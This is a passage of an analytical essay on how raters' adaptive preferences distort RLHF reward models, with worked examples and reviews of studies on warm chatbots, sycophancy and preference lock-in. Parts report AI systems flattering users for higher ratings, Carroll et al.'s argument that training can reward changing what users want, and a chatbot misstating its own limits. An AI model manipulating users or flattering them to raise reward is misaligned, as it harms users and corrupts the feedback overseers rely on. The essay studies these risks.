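A direct test of adaptation would need ratings from the same people before and after their options changed. Suppose a government began to publish well-written material in a neglected language. Researchers could ask speakers to compare natural and stilted answers beforehand and again a year later. They could do the same with speakers of a language whose situation had not changed. If only the first group moved towards natural answers, their earlier ratings had depended on what was available to them. Elster would still ask whether they had learned something or merely readjusted. A developer might need to know only that the earlier ratings were a poor guide to what people want when they have more options.

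### How adaptation can cancel a preference

Suppose, then, that some raters have adapted, and return to the natural answer A and the stilted answer B. Let 60% of raters pick A over B with probability 0.7. The other 40% have adapted and pick A with probability 0.2. The pooled share for A is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50

and the reward gap is log(0.50/0.50), which is zero. If the second group had also picked A with probability 0.7, the pooled share would have been 0.70 and the gap log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Adaptation in a minority of raters has removed the whole of A's advantage.

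If, as before, the two answers start out equally likely, and the penalty strength λ is 0.5, the trained system would give the stilted answer about 16% of the time without adaptation. With adaptation, it gives the stilted answer half the time to everyone, including users who share the majority's taste. If only 20% of raters had adapted, the gap would be about 0.41, less than half of what it would have been without adaptation. If more than 40% had adapted, B would get the higher reward.

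A developer who sees a share of 0.50 can't tell that any of this has happened. Every rater may be indifferent. The 40% may like short answers, or may be following a guideline that favours short answers. They may also have noticed a mistake in A that the others missed. Weighting the two groups differently would change the result, but the developer would first have to know which explanation was true.

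### Shared bias and random error

Developers can reduce random error by collecting more ratings. With 100 picks from the raters in the example, each from a different person, the observed share for A would usually fall between about 0.40 and 0.60. With 10,000 picks it would usually fall between 0.49 and 0.51. The estimate gets closer to 0.50, but without adaptation these raters would have picked A 70% of the time. We can write the observed share as

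0.70 − 0.20 + random error

where 0.20 is the effect of adaptation, a fall of 0.5 in the probability of picking A among 40% of the raters. More picks from the same population reduce the random error and leave the 0.20 unchanged. The developer becomes more certain of a figure that is still too low.

Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem as a reason more raters usually provide stronger evidence. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority will pick it about 98% of the time. But suppose the adapted group in our example made up 60% of the raters instead of 40%. A rater drawn at random would then have a 40% chance of picking A, and a majority of 101 raters would pick A only about 2% of the time. Adding raters from the same population would lower that percentage further.

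Careless raters do less damage. If a fifth of raters tossed a coin and the rest picked A with probability 0.7, the pooled share for A would be 0.66. The coin-tossers reduce A's lead, but no number of them can give B the lead, because they don't favour either answer.

Real inconsistency may do more harm than answering at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference and answer because the task requires it. In PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, they found that inconsistent raters tended to err in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

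Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters answer the same way when an item is repeated or reworded, and giving less weight to those who don't. They acknowledge that such checks miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something unusual. The checks would also miss a rater who settled for less years ago, because her preference may be stable by now.

In the example, a consistency check would favour the adapted raters. Asked twice to compare answers like A and B, an adapted rater answers the same way with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while the other raters do so with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would lose more of those who had not adapted. If the remaining raters then made fresh picks, the share for A would fall from 0.50 to about 0.48, and the stilted answer would get the higher reward.

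## Preferences adjusted to existing AI systems

The raters in the last example had adapted to poor writing in their language, a limit that existed before any AI system did. AI systems have limits of their own, and people who use them every day may adjust to those too. A rater who has adjusted judges new outputs by preferences that earlier systems helped to form. Her ratings train the next system, which in turn affects what later raters want. The developer both sets these limits and relies on ratings from people who have lived with them.

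### Four ways AI use can change what people want

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter threatening her landlord with legal action. It refuses and advises her to see a lawyer, whom she can't afford. After a few more refusals she stops asking, and some months later she says she wouldn't want a machine to write such a letter anyway. If she changed her mind only because she grew tired of refusals, she is like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. She might react the same way if the chatbot tried to write the letter but kept failing.

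She may also still want the letter but have stopped asking for it. Breakey would call her resigned, and she would pick the drafted letter as soon as a comparison offered it. A developer would find it hard to tell these cases apart from its records, because people don't rate answers to questions they no longer ask. If 100 tenants want such letters and 80 have given up, the developer sees requests from 20 and may conclude that few people want them. To find out more, it could allow the letters for a random half of its users and announce the change. Resigned tenants would ask for them at once, while tenants who had adapted would probably take longer because they would first have to start wanting the letters again.

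Preferences may adapt even without frustration. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite evidence that people on average prefer activities they find easy and avoid those they find difficult. A user who must rephrase a request six times to get a usable answer may come to like the task less just because it is tiresome.

Growing used to a style is a different process. Someone who has used one chatbot for a year may come to like headings, short lists and a cheerful opening sentence. Elster's account of sour grapes doesn't fit her well, because she had no frustrated desire to escape and, unlike the fox, need not think less of the styles she doesn't get. Her preference is still adaptive in the broad sense if she likes this style because it is the one she gets. We could check by asking whether her taste would change again after a year with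 a chatbot that wrote plain paragraphs.

Rating may change a rater's taste. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often come to place more value on what they have chosen and less on what they have rejected, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A rater who picks one of two styles she likes almost equally might start to prefer it. This is not adaptation to limited options, because both styles were available when she chose.

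A user can also learn from experience. If a chatbot has twice invented a clause in the tenant's lease, she may prefer a short answer that refers her to a housing charity over a confident page of legal argument. Elster would not call this adaptation, since she has learned something about the options. But she has learned it about one particular system. If the next one reads leases accurately, her preference for the short answer will be based on outdated information, and a developer who trains on it will get an overly cautious model. Dandekar and colleagues found this mistake in their simulations, where an agent scored lower if its rater expected too little of it.

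Finally, a chatbot can influence people through what it tells them. If it tells the tenant that threatening letters usually backfire and she drops the idea, her preference has changed because of the chatbot's answer, not because she lacks an option, so this is not adaptation in Elster's sense. It isn't necessarily manipulation either, because if the claim is true and she can check it, she has learned something. Franklin and colleagues follow Colburn in accepting preference change through learning and character planning, but object to processes that people are unaware of. Influence and adaptation can also combine. If a chatbot told her that no AI system can draft legal letters, when its developer had merely forbidden it to, she would be adapting to a limit that the chatbot had misdescribed.

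### A feedback loop that ends in complete satisfaction

A feature of an AI system, such as how readily it refuses requests, can be scored from 0 to 1. In this example, users want a score of 0 and the model scores 1. Satisfaction is 1 minus the distance between the two scores, so it starts at zero.

After some months of use, users' preferences have moved 30% of the way towards the model, from 0 to 0.3. Satisfaction has risen to 0.3, although the model has not changed. The developer then collects new ratings, finds that users want 0.3, and retrains the model to match. Satisfaction rises to 1, and because there is no gap left to close, preferences and model both stay at 0.3.

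Satisfaction would also have been 1 if the developer had built the model at 0 from the start, so we can't tell from complete satisfaction whether 0 was better. The final model scores only 0.7 by users' original wants. If the first model had been at 0.5 instead of 1, the model and users' wants would both have settled at 0.15, again with complete satisfaction. A developer who treats the final ratings as a discovery about what users want is partly measuring the effect of its own first design.

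These users fail Elster's reversal test because they strictly preferred a model at 0 to one at 0.3 and now strictly prefer the reverse. But they would also fail it if they had learned that a model that never refuses gives dangerous advice, in which case 0.3 would be better than what they first asked for. The arithmetic is the same whether users have given up, grown used to the model, learned something or believed what it told them. Giving them a model at 0 for a while would help distinguish these explanations, since adapted preferences should drift back towards 0 and learned ones should not.

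Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a similar loop between a person and her personal AI assistant. At each step, her values move a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's picture of them, and the picture moves a fraction b of the way towards her values. Both move at the same time, from where each stood at the step before. If she starts at 0, the assistant starts at 1 and nothing else affects them, both settle at

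a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, this is about 0.23, slightly less than 0.3 because she and the assistant now change at the same time. With b = 0.1, it is 0.75, so she ends up three-quarters of the way to where the assistant began, because a slow assistant keeps pulling her towards an outdated picture. Frequent retraining therefore reduces how far people drift but doesn't prevent it.

In the full model, people's values also respond to their friends and to what works in their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when its picture of people's values is close to their own. This can produce what they call a trust trap, in which the assistant and its users agree so closely that heavy use continues while both fall out of step with a changing world. Both this result and the 30% in the simpler example depend on assumed rates, so neither shows how far real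 users' values move.

### How much preferences change without AI

Experiments can show that people's preferences change, but a change is evidence of adaptation only if there is something people cannot get, their preferences shift towards what they can get, and learning or persuasion does not explain the shift better.

Preferences are unstable even when no AI system is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

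On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less steady when the features conflicted. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models for two sessions differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people had begun to consider fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

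Nobody in this study lost or gained an option, so it provides no evidence of adaptation, but it does give a baseline for how often people's answers change anyway. If researchers surveyed users before and after a year with a chatbot and found that 15% of their answers had changed, the changes might be only ordinary inconsistency. The direction of the changes would be better evidence of adaptation, because random switches tend to cancel out and changes caused by adaptation to a shared limit should not. A comparison group without the limit should not show the same shift.

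Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or none of these. They think the answer depends on why the person's preference changed, which her choices alone don't reveal. Elster reached much the same conclusion about ethics and history.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The best evidence about how AI use changes preferences over time comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it wanted a friendship. The coldest was formal and avoided anything personal. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version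 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After each conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

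Yet people grew more attached to the warm versions. The sadness they reported each week about conversations ending increased over the month, more steeply with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. People who had used a warm version also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

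The trial's results are mixed on whether people adapt to the AI they have. Each participant could use only one version, which limited their options in a sense. If people generally came to like the version they were given, ratings of the warm and cold versions should both have risen, but ratings of the warm ones fell. Users of the warm versions also differ from the fox, who wants the grapes less once he can't have them, because they wanted more of something they already had.

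The users of cold versions are the better candidates for adaptation. They may have grown used to a dry manner, or learned that a chatbot that gets to the point is pleasant to use. Moving half of them to a warm version at the end would have helped show which. If they had soon come to prefer the warm version and think less of the cold one, their earlier liking would look like adaptation. A lasting preference for the cold version would look more like learning. But everybody rated only the version they had, so the trial can't show whether anyone's ranking of the two reversed.

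Developers usually collect ratings after a single exchange, when a warm manner has its greatest advantage. A reward model trained on these ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy warmth after a month, even if the raters' preferences had not adapted to existing AI systems.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying customers. The protests could be seen as a clear case of people adapting to an AI system, since they had grown so attached to one model that they rejected its replacement.

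The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o still wanted the model after they lost access to it. Had their preferences adapted, they would have decided it had never been much good, like the fox who called the grapes he couldn't reach sour. Their attachment to GPT-4o did not come from disparaging what they couldn't have. Nor were they counteradaptive in Elster's sense, wanting something because they lacked it, since they had liked GPT-4o while they still had it. As far as we can tell, their ranking of GPT-4o and its replacement stayed the same when their available options changed, as Elster's reversal test requires.

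The attachment may still have formed through habit. Someone who used GPT-4o every day for a year might have become just as attached to any other model. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the last week of the month, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers had assigned participants their chatbots, so people can evidently become attached to a model they did not choose. This is a reason to doubt that the protests showed GPT-4o was the better model, but not a reason to say that the protesters had settled for less.

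The protests are also poor evidence of how everybody else reacted. A user who decided within a week that GPT-4o had been overrated would have had nothing to protest about, so the protests would not show whether people rationalised OpenAI's decision as San Franciscans seem to have rationalised the ban on plastic water bottles. Protest also makes most sense to people who think a decision can still be reversed, and for them the old model was not yet out of reach. A test for adaptation would have to survey a representative group of users before the withdrawal and again some months later, to see whether opinions of GPT-4o fell more among those who had lost it for good than among those who could get it back by paying. It would have to compare changes in opinion because people who pay probably liked the model more to begin with.

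### Flattering answers and suggested opinions

A preference for flattering answers could come from years of using flattering chatbots, or people may simply enjoy agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being the person whom most human readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read an answer that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

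In both experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the same model for similar questions. After the flattering answers, they were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined disputes, and 10% less willing in the real ones.

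In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so neither was a neutral adviser. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of a harsh critic, and the critic may have caused some of the difference in willingness to apologise. Still, the ratings favoured answers that made people less inclined to mend a quarrel, and a developer who trained on them would be training on that preference.

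People preferred the flattering answers after a single session, and what the chatbot told them changed how they judged the dispute. None of this required adaptation, since limits on what they could get don't explain the preference. Sen's warning about satisfaction applies here independently of Elster's, because people were pleased with answers that probably did them little good.

Writing assistants can influence people less openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

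*Reactive Writers* (2026) explains how this might happen. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas the assistant had suggested. A person could therefore approve of every sentence and still end up with a one-sided post. Its authors acknowledge that the study was not designed to establish cause and effect, so the explanation is tentative.

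This resembles adaptation in that what people endorse depends on a narrowed set of options. But Elster's fox knows about the grapes and can't reach them, whereas the writer could have made the opposing argument but didn't think of it. She is more like the women in Andhra Pradesh, who lacked information about what was possible. Showing her the missing arguments might be enough to change her view, even if no new option became available to her.

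The influence of AI systems can also leave people better informed. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An effect that lasts this long is more consistent with learning than with adaptation.

### Users and models repeating each other

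An AI model's influence on many users at once can become circular. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who are each trying to estimate some quantity. Each person makes her own noisy measurements and consults an AI model that has learned its answer from everyone's current opinions. She treats that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she and others already thought. The AI model then learns from her increased confidence, and the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

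Whether the group reaches the right answer depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the AI model gives each person's opinion, and the weight each person gives the model's. A weight of 1 means taking an opinion at full strength. The group eventually finds the right answer if the product is below 1, but settles on a false one and becomes ever more certain of it if the product is above 1. With 100 people, a weight of 0.1 in each direction gives a product of 1, so even quite sceptical users could be near the threshold.

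Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 AI agents, which started with varied opinions on four topics and eventually clustered near one extreme. For evidence about people, they examined 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. They asked whether the concepts in users' messages became less varied, and especially whether the trend changed when a new version of a model came into use.

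The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. An analysis that followed individual heavy users found falls on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have started bringing different tasks to the new versions.

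Even a clear result would have been about the ideas people mention, which are not the same as what they want. The mechanism might still affect whether people give up on something they want. If users generally believe that AI systems cannot do something, and a model trained on their writing repeats this, the users' belief and the model's output will seem to confirm each other. People would then adapt to a limit that the next system might not have.

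### Whether training rewards changing what people want

The changes in people's wants described so far have been side effects. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* whether training could reward a system for changing what people want. In the usual mathematical model, one fixed function gives the reward for each action. In their model, the function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

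In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them, so showing him one earns −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over three steps the total is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them over more than two steps, the best strategy is to convert him, even though he didn't initially want that. Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids this. But if he is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Retraining on new ratings might not change this, because as a believer he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that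 the system may do almost nothing.

They liken standard RLHF to judging an interaction by the person's state of mind at the end. A rater compares answers after reading them has already affected her. An answer can therefore score well by changing her judgment, if it flatters her, sounds authoritative or makes its weaknesses hard to see. Optimizing only one answer ahead rules out gradual efforts to change what people want, but it doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

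Another of their examples comes closer to adaptation. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health rather than hold her to her plan, because soothing her produces better ratings, and she may end up content with a poor diet. Elster denied that the benefit to rulers explains why their subjects want little, but a similar explanation could be true of an AI system's users, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward. If users who expect less give higher ratings, a system could learn to lower their expectations without anyone planning it.

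This is a formal argument with invented numbers. It shows that common training objectives can reward changing what people want, but not that any deployed system has learned to do so. To learn this, a system would also have to affect people's later ratings within the span of interaction that training covers, which is very short when people rate single answers.

In later work, Kanwal and Tran treat people's preferences as several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and want developers to govern how these change, while Tomašev and colleagues extend the question to whole populations. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues cover separate parts of the loop, but neither team completed it, which would require retraining a model on the preferences that its chatbots had helped to produce and then giving that model back to the same people.

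## Discounting, correcting or replacing adaptive preferences

A developer who suspects that some raters have settled for less could discount their ratings by giving them less weight, correct them by estimating what the raters would want without the adaptation, or replace them with a standard other than preference. Discounting and correcting both require knowing which ratings adaptation has affected, which ordinary preference data doesn't show.

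### Detecting adaptation

In *Sour grapes*, Elster says that preferences alone don't show whether adaptation has shaped them, and he compares them with beliefs. A man may have good reasons to think he is about to be promoted, but think so only because he wants it to be true. Similarly, a rater may give good reasons for preferring short answers, even though she came to prefer them because long answers in her language were always bad. Asking raters to explain their choices will therefore detect only some adaptation.

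Behaviour is no easier to interpret. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of lecture slides on learning from human preferences, describes two conference reviewers, one who writes 800 words per review and one who writes 400. The first looks more thorough, but he may be a professor with a light teaching load, while the second is a postdoc who writes her reviews at midnight. One would have to change the reviewers' circumstances to find out how much those circumstances matter.

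The before-and-after study of speakers of a neglected language could do this with a third stage, in which the better option disappears again. That would make it a rating study based on Elster's reversal test. Researchers could give the speakers a chatbot for nine months. For the first three months it would write only stilted answers, for the next three users could also get natural ones, and for the last three only stilted ones would be available again. A comparison group would have the stilted chatbot throughout. At the end of each three-month period, both groups would compare the same pairs of answers, each with a natural answer (A) and a stilted one (B).

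A rater who picks B, then A, then B again seems to want whatever she can get, as Elster's account of adaptation predicts. If she switches to A and still picks it after losing access to it, she may have learned what good writing is like. Elster also allows that a change in someone's options can release her from adaptation instead of making her adapt again, and a sign of release is that she now most wants something she cannot get. The study couldn't separate learning from release, but this hardly matters for the developer, since either way her first ratings were a poor guide to what she wants once she has known something better. A rater who picks B throughout may simply like short answers, or three months may have been too short to undo years of low expectations.

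Chance can also make a rater look as if she had adapted. If each period ended with a single pair, a rater whose wants never change and who picks B eight times in ten would pick B, then A, then B 12.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). If each period ended with nine pairs, and the researchers looked only at which kind of answer she picked more often, the figure would fall to about 2%. Extra pairs don't help with an indifferent rater who picks at random, because she will show the pattern one time in eight however many she judges. The comparison group would show how common such raters are. Raters might also guess the purpose of the study, or want A in the last period only because the researchers took it away, which Elster would call a counteradaptive preference.

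Even a clear result would be only the crude sign that Elster expected, and it would apply narrowly. A rater who has adapted to bad writing may still have high standards for medical advice, so one study couldn't justify doubting all her ratings.

### Giving adapted ratings less weight

Suppose the developer has somehow identified the raters who have adapted. In the earlier example, they were 40% of the total and picked A with probability 0.2, while the other 60% picked it with probability 0.7. If each adapted rater gets a weight of w and everyone else a weight of 1, the pooled share for A is

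(0.6 × 0.7 + w × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.4w)

The pooled average is 0.50 with equal weights. It rises to 0.46/0.80, or 0.575, if the adapted group gets half weight, and to 0.70 if that group gets none.

Whether 0.70 is right depends on what the adapted raters would have wanted if they had not adapted. Perhaps people who have always put up with bad writing would then value good writing more than anyone, and would pick A with probability 0.9. The share would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. The table shows what each figure means for users if the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.5.

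| Treatment of the adapted group | Share for A | Reward gap | How often the system gives the stilted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Half weight | 0.575 | 0.30 | 35% |
| No weight | 0.70 | 0.85 | 16% |
| Full weight for what they would have picked without adaptation | 0.78 | 1.27 | 7% |

Discounting can't reach 0.78, because a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.2 never exceeds 0.7. It reduces the influence of the adapted want but doesn't recover the missing one. Reaching 0.78 by weighting alone would take a weight of about −0.2 on the adapted raters' picks, which would count each pick partly as a vote for the answer the rater rejected.

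Discounting can also go too far. If the adapted raters would otherwise have picked A with probability 0.4, the correct share for A would be 0.58. Half weight would be almost exactly right, and zero weight would overstate the support for A. The developer therefore needs some idea of what these raters would have wanted before it can choose a weight. If it knew that probability, it could use it directly instead of discounting anyone.

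In practice it would also misidentify people. Suppose the developer ignores everyone who meets a rough criterion, such as living in a region with few books in the language. The criterion covers three-quarters of the raters who have adapted and a quarter of those who haven't. The share for A then rises only to about 0.61, and for every 100 raters, the developer ignores 15 whose ratings had nothing wrong with them.

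A possible refinement is to discount picks instead of people. A complaint from someone with few options can be stronger evidence than her contentment, so the developer might count an adapted rater fully when she picks A and by half when she picks B. The share for A would then be about 0.60. But this rule favours A by design. If picks of B counted for nothing, the adapted group could only support A, even if every member sincerely liked short answers. Begon saw the same danger of circularity in Nussbaum's list.

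The weighting schemes researchers have proposed address problems other than adaptation. Stanford compares weighting people by how much data they supply, weighting them equally, and weighting groups so that each has proportional influence. If the adapted raters each do twice as many comparisons as the others because they need the money, weighting by volume lowers the share for A from 0.50 to about 0.41. Equal weighting brings it back to 0.50 but no higher, because it doesn't correct for the adaptation.

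Some proposals would do the opposite of discounting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that for judgments of harm, developers might select the raters whom an output would affect most, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, partly because people exposed to a harm tend to know more about it. But the same people may also have had the fewest options, and a developer worried about adaptation would be tempted to count their judgments less. The two policies are compatible if the developer distinguishes between the kinds of judgment raters make. A woman's experience of insulting answers makes her a better judge of which answers insult people, but not of whether users should expect more than not being insulted.

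### Letting people try what they lack

A developer could let raters with adapted preferences try the alternatives they lack, to find out what they are missing. In *Sour grapes*, Elster considers a "systematic policy of experimentation", under which people would try new alternatives without committing themselves. Society would then act on preferences that people had formed through experience, which would still be their own and not those of some superior body. But he thinks that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside, though better informed when they chose where to live, "would have less substance as persons".

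For most AI outputs this drawback seems negligible, because a few months of well-written answers don't harm anyone's character. It is more serious for AI companions, because trying one may create the want that the trial was supposed to reveal. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues got no detectable emotional or social benefit from a month with a warm chatbot. A developer who treated their later wishes as better informed than their earlier ones might still conclude that the participants had been missing AI companionship.

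People may also adapt to the trial, as Elster's farm labourer might adapt to the city. The rating study therefore withdraws the natural answers at the end. Many users would resent that, though the developer could restore the answers after the study.

A developer can run a trial only if it can provide the missing option. If its model writes a language badly, the developer can pay people to write natural answers, but it can't offer users something that nobody yet knows how to make. It must also decide which missing options are worth trying, and users are unlikely to suggest those they have stopped thinking about. Otherwise the method is practical, since it would differ from Kirk and colleagues' trial mainly in letting the same people use more than one version.

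### Public discussion

Elster's essays discuss another way to correct preferences, which he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this view, politics should change people's preferences through public debate instead of adding up what they already want. Elster says the view assumes that nobody in a debate about the common good can argue for a policy merely on the ground that it suits them, and that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.

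Raters could debate in the same way which answer a chatbot should give everyone. A woman who finds stilted answers good enough would have to explain why other speakers of her language should put up with them, and she might hear from someone who had read better ones. Much of the trouble in pooling comes from applying raters' preferences to other users, and debate would address this because she would consider people in other circumstances before choosing.

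Elster is largely sympathetic to Habermas but raises seven objections. One is that discussion takes time and will rarely produce agreement before somebody has to decide, so it can supplement the pooling of preferences but never replace it. Another is that people with time for politics are disproportionately privileged. A discussion among raters might therefore leave out the people whose low expectations it was meant to examine, unless the developer paid them to take part.

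The most serious objection to discussion as a remedy for adaptive preferences is conformity. Elster notes that people may change their real preferences once they see which way the majority leans, even if they vote in secret. He would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. In *Sour grapes* he adds that this conformity needs no force or manipulation, because dissenters may come to agree with the majority simply to reduce dissonance. If 60 speakers in 100 have adapted to stilted writing, discussion could turn their modest majority for the stilted answer into unanimity.

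Elster also contrasts the errors people make privately, which may partly cancel out, with the coordinated errors of a group whose members reinforce each other's mistakes. Pooling already has trouble with shared errors, and discussion could add to them. In his historical examples, the citizens of ancient Greece took extensive precautions against demagogues, while American town meetings sometimes led to witch hunts. He concludes that the rules of discussion need careful design. For raters, it would be sensible to record each person's pick before and after the discussion and to include people who have had better options in every group.

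### Asking people to filter their own preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Laundering preferences* that people can acceptably correct their own preferences by censoring them. Elster presents this argument as a reply to those who think that the only alternative to adding up existing preferences is objectionable censorship. For example, a voter may notice that he supports a policy out of spite and leave that wish out when he votes.

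Laundering works for spite because people can usually recognise it in themselves. Adaptation happens without a person noticing, so a rater told to set aside any preference she has merely settled for may honestly find none. The instruction would work better if it came with information. She might reconsider, for example, if she learned that most speakers who had used a well-written chatbot came to prefer natural answers. But then the correction would come mostly from the information and whoever selected it.

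Sen has suggested consulting people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish to want cigarettes less. Elster considers this useful for some purposes but not a general solution. Adaptation can affect these higher-order preferences too, as with the woman who wants to stop wanting to disobey.

An AI system might instead estimate what people would want if they knew more or thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, since some preferences change because people learn. They doubt it works for preferences that have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preference may be no better or worse informed than the old one. The worker who stopped wanting a promotion may already know everything about the supervisor's job, so telling her more about it would not help the developer choose between what she wants now and what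 she wanted before the freeze.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a proposal for designing AI systems and institutions together around what people value. They argue that anyone who launders preferences has to use norms that don't come from the preferences themselves. Somebody must decide, for example, what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable, and a ranking of options can't settle either question. This seems right. Laundering can still be useful, but a developer who launders ratings is already relying partly on a standard other than preference.

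### Estimating the missing want

The developer could try to avoid these difficulties by correcting the ratings statistically, but the usual reward model doesn't allow this because it gives each output one fixed reward. If the developer trained it on all three periods of the rating study, it would average the picks people made with and without access to natural answers.

Stanford suggests adding a term for a person's circumstances, such as the number of papers a reviewer already has to read. A term that lowers the appeal of every output equally would cancel out when a rater compares two of them. To represent adaptation, it has to change the gap between the outputs. For the adapted raters we can write the gap as

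r + d

where r is the gap they would have without adaptation, and d is the effect of living without good writing. These raters pick A 20% of the time, so r + d = log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

That is one equation with two unknowns. If the raters would otherwise have picked A 90% of the time, r is 2.20 and d is −3.58. If they would have picked it 70% of the time, like everyone else, r is 0.85 and d is −2.23. If they have always liked stilted answers, r is −1.39 and d is zero. All three explanations fit the ratings equally well, but they imply corrected shares of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.50. More ratings from the same people wouldn't show which is correct.

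The developer could estimate r from people who resemble the adapted raters but have better options. This assumes that the two groups would want the same things in the same circumstances, but the developer may be worrying about the adapted group precisely because its needs are different. The rating study would give a more direct estimate, based on the choices people make while natural answers are available. That estimate would still be too high if some of those people had merely adapted to the better chatbot.

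The developer could instead make the weaker assumption that adaptation can only have pushed raters towards the stilted answer. Without adaptation, the adapted 40% would then have picked A with a probability between 0.2 and 1, so the right share for A lies between 0.50 and 0.82. That range is too wide to set a reward, but it gives the developer a reason not to reward B more than A. The developer would need to know only which way adaptation pushes, which is often easier to judge than how far.

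### Capability thresholds

If the developer replaced preferences with another measure, it would not have to work out what raters would want if their preferences hadn't adapted. Sen and Nussbaum would ask what an answer enables people to do. If the question is how to apply for a benefit, the developer could test whether readers can complete the form correctly afterwards. Suppose 85% can after reading the natural answer and 60% can after reading the stilted one. A threshold of 80% would rule out the stilted answer even if most raters prefer it, and the developer could still use preferences to choose between answers that pass.

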